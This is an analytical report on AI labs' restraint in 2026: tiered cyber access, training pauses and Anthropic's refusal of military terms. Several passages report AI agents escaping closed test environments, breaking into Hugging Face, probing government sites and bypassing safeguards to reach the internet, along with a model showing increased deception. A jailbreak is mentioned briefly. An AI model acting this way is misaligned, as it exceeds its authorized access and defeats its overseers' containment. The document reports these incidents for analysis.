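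OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) showed how GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking worked at three levels of access. The public version refused to write code to exploit a published flaw, while the version for verified defenders wrote it. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to selected defenders of critical infrastructure from May 7, would try the attack on a live target. OpenAI said this version was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, not much more capable.

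| 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organizations |
| April 14 | OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security companies, organizations and researchers |
| Late April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards against hacking |
| May 7 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure |
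| June 9 | Anthropic's Fable 5 | The public, with safeguards on cybersecurity and biology |

OpenAI thus restricted the use of GPT-5.5 for hacking but not access to the model. Someone who wanted help with ordinary programming could use GPT-5.5 but not Mythos Preview. OpenAI's approach was a weaker precaution, because anyone who got around the safeguards would have a very capable hacking tool. But Anthropic took much the same approach with Fable 5 less than two months later. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 earlier or weakened its safeguards because Mythos Preview was unavailable.

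The two companies' programs for security workers later became more alike. In October, Anthropic expanded its verification program, with three levels of access that security teams could apply for. It had mentioned plans for such a program in April, so it was not necessarily copying OpenAI.

In August, OpenAI delayed its next-generation Astra model because its own tests found critical hacking abilities, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic had held back Mythos for the same reason four months earlier.

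### Google and Chinese developers

As a launch partner in Project Glasswing, Google had access to Mythos Preview, a competitor's best model, but it does not seem to have had a comparable model of its own to release or withhold. On a test by the security company Irregular, in which models must carry out complete attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded 29% of the time and Google's Gemini 3 Pro never did. Gemini 3 Pro came out in 2025, however, so this result may understate what Google's models could do by spring 2026.

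There is too little public evidence about the hacking ability of Chinese models to say whether any of them came close to Mythos Preview. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's ability. If so, part of that ability was already available to anyone. But recognizing a flaw is easier than searching a large program for it, and writing a working attack is a separate task.

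### How far ahead Mythos was

The most thorough comparison is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of how well models exploit flaws, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

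Earlier tests understated this gap for two reasons. Some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners. Several tests were also too easy to separate the best models. When the AI Security Institute tested the stronger version on a second simulated attack, the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed every attempt.

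Epoch AI's figures imply a smaller lead over OpenAI than the headline number. A model following the trend would reach GPT-5.5's level in late July 2026 and Mythos Preview's level in early November. GPT-5.5 was therefore about three and a half months of ordinary progress behind, though the estimate is uncertain enough that the true gap could be much smaller. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, did not think Mythos broke the trend after accounting for its size and the time since earlier models. He thought the change was that developers could again make models larger. If so, a rival with enough computing power might catch up faster than the trend implies.

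The advantage was also mostly in exploiting flaws. Epoch AI was unsure how much better Mythos Preview was at finding them. At 21 major organizations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But the organizations were also spending much more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the tools the project already used.

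### Whether the lead made restraint affordable

Anthropic's lead of three and a half months let it wait nine weeks and still release the better product. According to The Next Web, Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 on every major benchmark when it came out. This fits the prediction that a developer far ahead of its rivals loses little by holding back. Anthropic also believed at the time that it had at least six months, so a short delay would have seemed to do it little harm.

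However, a company with a large lead loses some of the benefit if it doesn't sell its best model widely. If Anthropic was ahead by about 15 weeks, it spent 9 of them without offering its best model to most customers. This is only a rough guide to what it gave up, because the index measures hacking rather than general usefulness.

Anthropic's lead reduced the risk of losing ground to rivals by restricting Mythos Preview, and it also made the restriction more useful. If a model with the same abilities had already been public, withholding Mythos Preview would have protected almost no one. It is therefore hard to know whether Anthropic held back because the risk was low or because holding back would do some good. Both reasons would have been weaker for a company only slightly ahead.

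Amodei listed the delay of Mythos among safety decisions that he called very costly to Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that these decisions were expensive, but thought that other legitimate considerations had forced several of them. Government pressure may have been one such consideration for Mythos. In late April, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had urged Anthropic not to give more organizations access to the model. The decision on April 7 may have been entirely Anthropic's own, but after the White House intervened, Anthropic would have had to defy the government to reverse it.

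Anthropic's sales show no obvious loss from the restriction, as its revenue was high in May while the model was still restricted. OpenAI's business was sluggish early in the year and picked up only in July, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*, a news report copied to the Link mailing list. Any customers OpenAI took from Anthropic in April and May were not enough to lift its overall results. Anthropic might still have grown faster with Mythos on sale.

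Evidence in the same report suggests that the lost sales were modest. Fable 5 was expensive, and by late summer businesses were spending more on Opus 5, a smaller and cheaper Anthropic model released in late July. Government rules on data retention may also have put customers off Fable 5, so its sales are an imperfect guide to what Mythos Preview would have earned in April. But they suggest that many customers did not need the most capable model enough to pay for it.

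### Other reasons to restrict the model

Some people thought the announcement was advertising. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted a skeptic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and suspected Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden". The podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had warned about Mythos in a video, later put the chance that its abilities had been overstated at 50%, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* Willison (2026) was more sympathetic from the start, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

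The AI Security Institute's results and Epoch AI's review have since answered the strongest version of this criticism by showing that the model was unusually good at exploiting flaws. But Anthropic could have been right about the danger and still have benefited from the attention, because calling a model too capable to release also tells future customers how capable the company's models are.

Anthropic may also have limited access because it was short of computing capacity. Mythos Preview's price was two and a half times Fable 5's, which suggests that it was expensive to run. Anthropic could give its partners $100 million of free use, enough for up to 4 trillion input tokens at the listed price, but serving the public would have taken far more capacity. Even Fable 5 was at first included in Anthropic's subscriptions only for a promotional period due to end on June 22. That limit is consistent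 with a shortage, but Anthropic may simply have wanted heavy users to pay more.

The restriction also favored some customers over others. The launch partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. They also run much of the software other companies depend on, so a program to protect critical software could hardly have excluded them. Smaller companies had a stronger case for complaint, because their systems could also be attacked and most had no way to apply. OpenAI's program was more open to them, although OpenAI had an obvious commercial interest in pointing this out.

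### The forced withdrawal in June

On June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a model modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked at Anthropic. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

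Techzine reported that the government had received a tip, through Amazon's chief executive, about a jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards). In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that the method was narrow and that its results were widely available from other models, including GPT-5.5. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

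Anthropic had no choice, so this was not restraint. It is still a useful comparison because Anthropic could not time its absence from the market to limit the harm to itself. GPT-5.5 became the strongest publicly available model without OpenAI having to do anything.

Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the government's action, and then recovered, according to the report on the Link mailing list. The 19-day absence had a noticeable effect, while the nine weeks of voluntary restriction had not. Customers may have reacted more strongly to losing a model they had started to use than to never having had it, and they didn't know how long the ban would last. The difference may also be partly one of measurement, because people expected Fable 5 to bring in money in June and noticed when it did not, whereas nobody had forecast any public sales of Mythos Preview in April.

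Data on where users went are limited. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, total traffic grew during June while Anthropic's share fell. Most of the lost share went to GLM, a family of Chinese models. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they probably moved more readily than most of Anthropic's customers. Because total traffic grew, Anthropic's smaller share does not necessarily mean that it lost users.

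OpenAI could not take full advantage either, because in early July its next model, GPT-5.6, was still available only to 20 approved organizations. Techzine linked the delay to the dispute over Fable 5. OpenAI's larger gains came after GPT-5.6 went on general sale that month at a much lower price than Fable 5. Its annualized revenue rose 35% in part of a quarter, to more than $40 billion. On July 12, Willison (2026) thought OpenAI was winning users because Anthropic's subscribers did not know how long they would keep Fable 5. By then the ban was over, and the uncertainty came from Anthropic's own subscription terms.

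Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, when it made an operating loss on revenue of about $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Mowshowitz attributed the weak quarter to customers' dislike of several Claude models, the data-retention rules, possible seasonal effects and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the government could impose similar restrictions again and that these might damage its reputation with customers (Business Standard, 2026, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*).

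## Pauses and delays in training frontier models in 2026

Anthropic could keep using Claude Mythos Preview for its own research while it restricted everyone else's access. From August 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic also slowed the training of new models. These slowdowns fit models of AI races most closely, because the developer gives up progress as well as sales. OpenAI also dropped a planned release during this period.

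| When (2026) | What the company held back | Reason | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models | Safeguards had to catch up with capabilities | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained internet access | 11 days |
| Late September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November instead |
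| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Security and alignment work | At least six weeks |

### OpenAI's pause in August

In July, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model when its agents escaped the closed test environment and reached the internet. They broke into Hugging Face because it might hold models and data they needed to complete the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It then checked each type of work before allowing that work to resume.

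On August 7, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in its forthcoming Astra model (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). By "critical", OpenAI means that a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, required it to slow down, so it paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

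On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold while the company looked for evidence from smaller runs that its models were behaving as intended. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the two-week pause as the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the attack involving Hugging Face had made them more urgent.

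OpenAI's own post said the two weeks had already passed, although ABC News wrote that the company "would pause" some training. Cailian Press, a Chinese financial news agency, concluded that the pause must have begun at least two weeks before the announcement. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reported that some of the work had already resumed. Rivals therefore learned of the pause when it was largely over. They had known since August 7 that OpenAI was slowing its work on Astra, but that gave them little time to change their plans.

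The new safeguards may put OpenAI at a greater disadvantage than the pause did. OpenAI estimated that monitoring models during training uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. A competitor without such monitoring could use that computing power for something else, and it would keep that advantage after the pause ended.

Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was at the critical level and described stronger safeguards for its release. Mowshowitz listed Astra's strength among the causes of Anthropic's weak third quarter, so the slowdown did not keep the model off the market for long.

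Anthropic had disclosed three intrusions by its models during safety tests in July. In early August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during a routine evaluation, according to Yicai. Anthropic still did not announce a matching pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were releasing some models to selected partners first and that neither was stopping.

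There is no sign that Anthropic sped up either. It released Opus 5 in late July, before OpenAI announced any slowdown, so the launch cannot have been a response. Anthropic was already well ahead in sales, with second-quarter revenue of more than $11.5 billion, according to Yicai. OpenAI's was $6.7 billion, up 18% from the first quarter. OpenAI then gained ground during the quarter in which it paused, but those sales came from models it had trained earlier, and any harm from a training pause would show up later.

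### The endorsements of September 12

Staff at the leading labs had been asking for a slower pace since July in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged governments to help build tools that could slow automated AI development, and more than 1,300 lab employees had signed the statement by August, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*.

Amodei took up the phrase in his September 12 essay. He worried that AI models were speeding up the development of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The attack on Hugging Face had also persuaded him that a more capable and equally misaligned group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

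The heads of three rival labs endorsed the essay within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown but now wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the labs needed to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. In an interview released the same day, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

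Amodei's plan for pacing has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
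3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, particularly China, while keeping their controls on exports.

A company can take only the first step on its own, and Anthropic committed to it immediately. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Fudenberg and Koh suggest a similar arrangement to make pacing easier to sustain.

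Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. But he also wrote that democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead over China without letting Chinese projects pull ahead, and he has put that lead at six to twelve months at most. The plan's first two steps could therefore gain only part of the time he wants, and the rest would depend on China slowing down too.

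The endorsements set no date or speed limit, and they were followed mostly by more outside scrutiny. Anthropic started working with embedded evaluators, and on November 16 OpenAI announced its own, from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. On September 28, OpenAI had argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI's use of embedded evaluators is the best evidence that one lab's step encouraged another to follow, although the White House Accord had also called for similar measures in the meantime. Evaluators do not slow training by themselves, so a company can adopt them without giving a rival much advantage.

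### OpenAI's second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

Eight days after Altman endorsed pacing, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. A research model had bypassed the company's safeguards and gained limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* called the pause the second in three months. Training resumed on October 1. OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

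The breach is enough to explain the pause, though the timing might suggest that OpenAI was acting on Amodei's essay. A company whose models have just escaped has to repair its containment whether or not its competitors are slowing down. Even so, OpenAI gave up 11 days of work on its best models when it could have continued that work with weaker safeguards.

On September 28, while training was still paused, news emerged that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. The model had shown more deception and had trouble staying within authorized tasks, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI held back a product rather than a training run, and customers probably waited only a few weeks longer than planned for an upgrade, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

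Competitors released models in the meantime. The Next Web reported that the French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 by November. Mistral could hardly have trained and prepared a model of that size in the month after the news about GPT-6.1, so the work must already have been well under way. Anthropic could more easily have changed the launch date of Fable 5.2, but no public account suggests that it did.

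### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the security around its model weights and the quality of its alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that it also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to safety projects. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026).

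If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest American rival, the six-week delay would use up almost half of its lead. Against a Chinese rival six to twelve months behind, it would use up between an eighth and a quarter. The actual loss could be smaller, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models and may prepare a better training run in the extra time. It could also be larger, because the transferred staff are no longer advancing the frontier.

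Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model in research meant to make future models more capable, which gives staff some time to examine it first. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Amodei regards the waiting period as a small first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

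The direct effect on speed is modest. If Anthropic trained such a model every three months, the newest one would be unavailable for capabilities research about 15% of the time. Progress would slow by less than that, because researchers could use the previous model while they waited. If Anthropic trained one every month, the same wait would make the newest model unavailable nearly half the time, so the rule restrains development most when self-improvement is fastest. However, Anthropic decides for itself which models advance the frontier, and outsiders would need inside access to check that it had waited.

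Amodei presented both measures as first steps toward following rules he wants Congress to impose on everyone. His five principles for legislation are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He still considered stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

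Anthropic did not announce the delay until the last day of November, so rivals had little chance to exploit it that month. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which cannot have been a response to the announcement, although OpenAI might have heard of the decision privately. Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on December 1, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Amazon must have prepared it well before Amodei's announcement.

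### The limits proposed by Altman and Brockman

A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that the labs agree on how far the abilities of superintelligent AI may exceed those of people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

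Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which it called its "closest approximation of model IQ". Leahy had used this measure of text prediction to compare his replica with GPT-2. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it as a shared measure the week before and published the company's scores. Altman and Brockman thought the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

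Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number that different labs could calculate on the same text, but it mainly reflects what a model learns in pretraining. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training OpenAI paused in August, can make a model much better at hacking or at working as an agent without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore miss some of the dangers that led to the pauses.

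Constantin noted that the proposal also named no first limit, no one to check compliance and no penalty. In his commentary on the essay (2026), the education technology writer Stephen Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair criticism of the proposal as a commitment, since it did not require OpenAI to do anything by a certain date. It is less fair if the essay was meant to open negotiations, because limits that one company sets for itself would not bind the others.

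In August, Altman said that the whole field would need to coordinate but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". OpenAI's main argument for shared rules was that cautious labs would otherwise fall behind. Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". The company thus accepts the central prediction of the race models, but its pauses have been too short to test it well.

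### Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and DeepSeek

No other large developer is publicly known to have paused training in a comparable way. On December 1, Gangwar (2026) was still asking in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* whether anyone else would follow Anthropic.

Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its planned June release, but Google was trying to catch up with the best American models at the time, so the model was more likely unfinished than deliberately withheld. When Hassabis gave his endorsement months later, he did not mention a hold on any particular model. Musk's support was more surprising, but SpaceXAI is not known to have slowed a training run as a result.

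Meta had disclosed an autonomous hack by one of its models during the summer, so it had direct experience of the danger that alarmed OpenAI and Anthropic, but it was not among the four labs whose leaders endorsed pacing on September 12. As for DeepSeek and other Chinese developers, Berkowitz wrote that no one in China was having the same kind of moment. But Chinese companies do not always disclose their plans, so a quiet delay would be easy to miss.

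If these companies continued as planned, they narrowed the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic by a few weeks at most. A six-week delay by the leader could matter a good deal to a company two months behind, but it does not help one a year behind win customers.

### Doubts about the pauses, and the replies

Critics have questioned whether the companies gave up much. Cailian Press described OpenAI's August announcement as the latest fashion in showing off powerful models. Commenters quoted by Yicai pointed out that outsiders could not check whether the security work was complete. Some suspected that companies might use a pause "for safety" as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. OpenAI was also short of computing capacity by September, and stopping a training run can free chips to serve customers.

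These suspicions are hard for outsiders to rule out, but they fit some of the decisions better than others. OpenAI's August pause followed a rule it had published earlier, and in September it had a specific breach to repair. A company making excuses for a failed run would not normally need to admit that its agents had broken into another business or escaped onto the internet. Both incidents embarrassed OpenAI, and California sued it over the first.

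The objection that the pauses followed accidents is stronger. A company may stop after an accident because it has to, which reveals little about whether it would hold back when nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic's delay is better evidence, since Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it. But Anthropic had experienced less serious incidents earlier in the year, so it was not acting on theory alone.

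Some critics also suspect that the leading developers want regulation that suits them. On September 12, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace frontier development without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Anthropic has since delayed a training run by six weeks on its own, and announced the delay after the midterm elections. By Sacks's test, this counts in its favor, although six weeks is a small sacrifice for a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

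The details of Amodei's proposals also fit poorly with the charge of regulatory capture. He wants federal law to set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further in most areas, and he wants companies that comply to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company trying to protect itself through regulation would usually ask for the opposite on both points. A limit on how fast frontier models advance would also restrict the leading developers first and give others time to catch up. But it could stop those others from overtaking the leaders, and audits burden small companies more, so whether the proposals would favor the leaders depends largely on which developers the law would cover.

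Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei about state laws and liability but thought Anthropic's precautions were far from adequate. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argued that by racing toward superintelligence itself, Anthropic encourages others to do the same, even as it encourages them to copy its safety practices. On this view, a six-week delay does little to offset the acceleration caused by such a strong competitor. Amodei replies that a leading company can pull the others more strongly toward better practices.

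### What would show exploitation

So far, there is no public evidence that any company brought forward a training run or launch, or weakened its safeguards, because OpenAI or Anthropic had slowed down. This is only weak evidence that none did, because OpenAI's August pause was nearly over when rivals heard of it, its September pause lasted less than two weeks, and Anthropic's delay has been public only since November 30.

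The events slightly favor the prediction that companies hold back when they see a danger to all of them. The two companies that slowed training had both lost control of models during tests. But OpenAI's pauses ended before Anthropic's delay began, except possibly the pause in OpenAI's largest run. Neither company has yet shown that it would keep a training run on hold because the other was doing the same.

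Several developments in the first half of 2027 would be informative:

- OpenAI, Google or another close rival starts a large training run earlier than it had planned, and internal documents, staff or embedded evaluators link the change to Anthropic's delay. A launch date alone would reveal little, because a model released early in the year was probably already in training in November.
- OpenAI goes ahead with its largest reinforcement learning run without the evidence of alignment that it said it needed, or allows live internet access in frontier training again. This would be most telling if the company cited competition as the reason.
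- A rival uses Anthropic's delay to win over customers or researchers who would otherwise have stayed.
- Anthropic starts pretraining in January although its security and alignment work is unfinished, or drops the 14-day wait, and says that competitors left it no choice. This would show that the company feared exploitation, but not that it had happened.

If another leading lab delayed a training run or adopted a similar waiting period while Anthropic was still holding back, that would be evidence against the prediction that rivals would exploit restraint. The evidence would be strongest if that lab was close enough to overtake Anthropic and had not recently had an accident.

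## Refused uses: military contracts and face recognition

When a developer delays a training run, outsiders can rarely tell whether a rival changed its plans in response. A refused customer is easier to follow because it usually keeps looking for a supplier, and the replacement often becomes public. The replacements became public after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 and after Google withdrew from the military's Project Maven in 2018. Outsiders can also see when another company sells a product that a developer withheld. Google and Facebook both withheld tools that could identify strangers by their faces, and a start-up called Clearview AI later sold one.

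### The limits Anthropic asked for

Anthropic accepted military work, but it did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement. Metz's *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) described it as the only company that had supplied the Pentagon with AI for classified systems. In the summer of 2025 it had signed a contract worth up to $200 million, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

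In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion. Amodei refused on February 26.

Amodei gave a different reason for each limit in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent this. On weapons, he objected mainly that current models were not reliable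 enough. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, and offered to help make them more reliable.

The second reason is close to a claim that the product was not ready. But the Pentagon was willing to buy it anyway, so Anthropic still gave up something of value.

On February 27, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products, as Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported. Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. He allowed six months to switch to another supplier, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The government had never applied the "supply-chain risk" label to an American company. Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, called the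 decision "attempted corporate murder", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*.

### The contract OpenAI signed

OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work a few hours later, Fortune (2026) reported. The company had stayed out of such work because, it said, its safeguards were not ready. The new contract let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", which was essentially the condition Anthropic had rejected.

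In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third against high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores. It planned to enforce them partly by operating its own safety filters, keeping security-cleared employees involved, and running the models only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones.

The contract's wording was weaker than the red lines. It prohibits the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI responded that the contract refers to those rules as they stood at the time, so the government could not loosen the limit by rewriting them. The first version also did not clearly cover the purchased data that worried Amodei. On March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans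 that explicitly includes commercially acquired data. OpenAI said intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations doubted OpenAI's claim that it had secured everything Anthropic wanted.

OpenAI gained this business at least sooner than it would have if Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms, so the case meets the definition of exploitation. OpenAI did not necessarily set out to harm Anthropic. It told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a risk and asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms. Altman said the designation set an "extremely scary precedent", according to The Hacker News' *Pentagon Designates Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI had little to lose by saying this once it had the contract, but it also had an interest in the principle, since the government could treat OpenAI the same way in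 a future dispute.

OpenAI might eventually have won classified work without the dispute. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the disagreement with Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal probably led the Pentagon to look for other suppliers sooner than it otherwise would have, and it removed Anthropic from the competition.

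### Seven months to replace Claude

Signing a new supplier took hours, but replacing Claude took much longer. Before the break, an official had conceded to Axios that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because the other companies were "just behind" in specialized government applications. The military also uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to sort and analyze intelligence, and the software company had built parts of it with Claude. Palantir would have to rebuild those parts, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026).

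The military reportedly kept using Claude in the war with Iran after Trump's order (Ticong, 2026, *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*). In March the Pentagon began bringing in OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud, according to heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements.

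By September 10, Michael put the transition at about 90% complete and said the Maven work had moved "months ago". *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) cites a BBC report that the Pentagon missed an end-of-August target but had stopped using Claude altogether by October 5. The full replacement therefore took a little over seven months.

Michael also said that military users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He had helped bring about the change, so he was not neutral. The users may also have been comparing new OpenAI models with an older version of Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports a less flattering account from an official, who said that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. The official attributed the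 difference to restrictions on those systems, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email. Neither account shows which company's model was better for the job.

### What the refusal cost Anthropic and what it brought in

The $200 million Pentagon contract was small for Anthropic, equal to about a day and a half of sales at the $47 billion annual rate its revenue reached in May. The ban on dealings with contractors was potentially far more expensive, because many large companies do some military work. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic was losing big partnerships with defense contractors.

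The dispute also made Claude popular. Anthropic said that more than a million people signed up every day in the first week of March. Claude became the most popular AI app in Apple's app store in over 20 countries, ahead of ChatGPT and Gemini. Fortune attributed the surge to people siding with the company's moral stance. But signing up was free, and about 830,000 people would have to subscribe at $20 a month for a year to bring in $200 million. More people than that signed up in a single day, but an unusually large share of them would have had to subscribe and keep paying.

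The surge shows that a refusal can win customers as well as lose them, at least when it is public and the other side is unpopular with many potential users. Anthropic might have gained much less if it had quietly declined to renew the contract. Other refusals may have cost it more. In his February statement, Amodei said Anthropic had given up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. It is harder to tell whether rivals exploited that decision, because private customers do not have to announce where they went instead.

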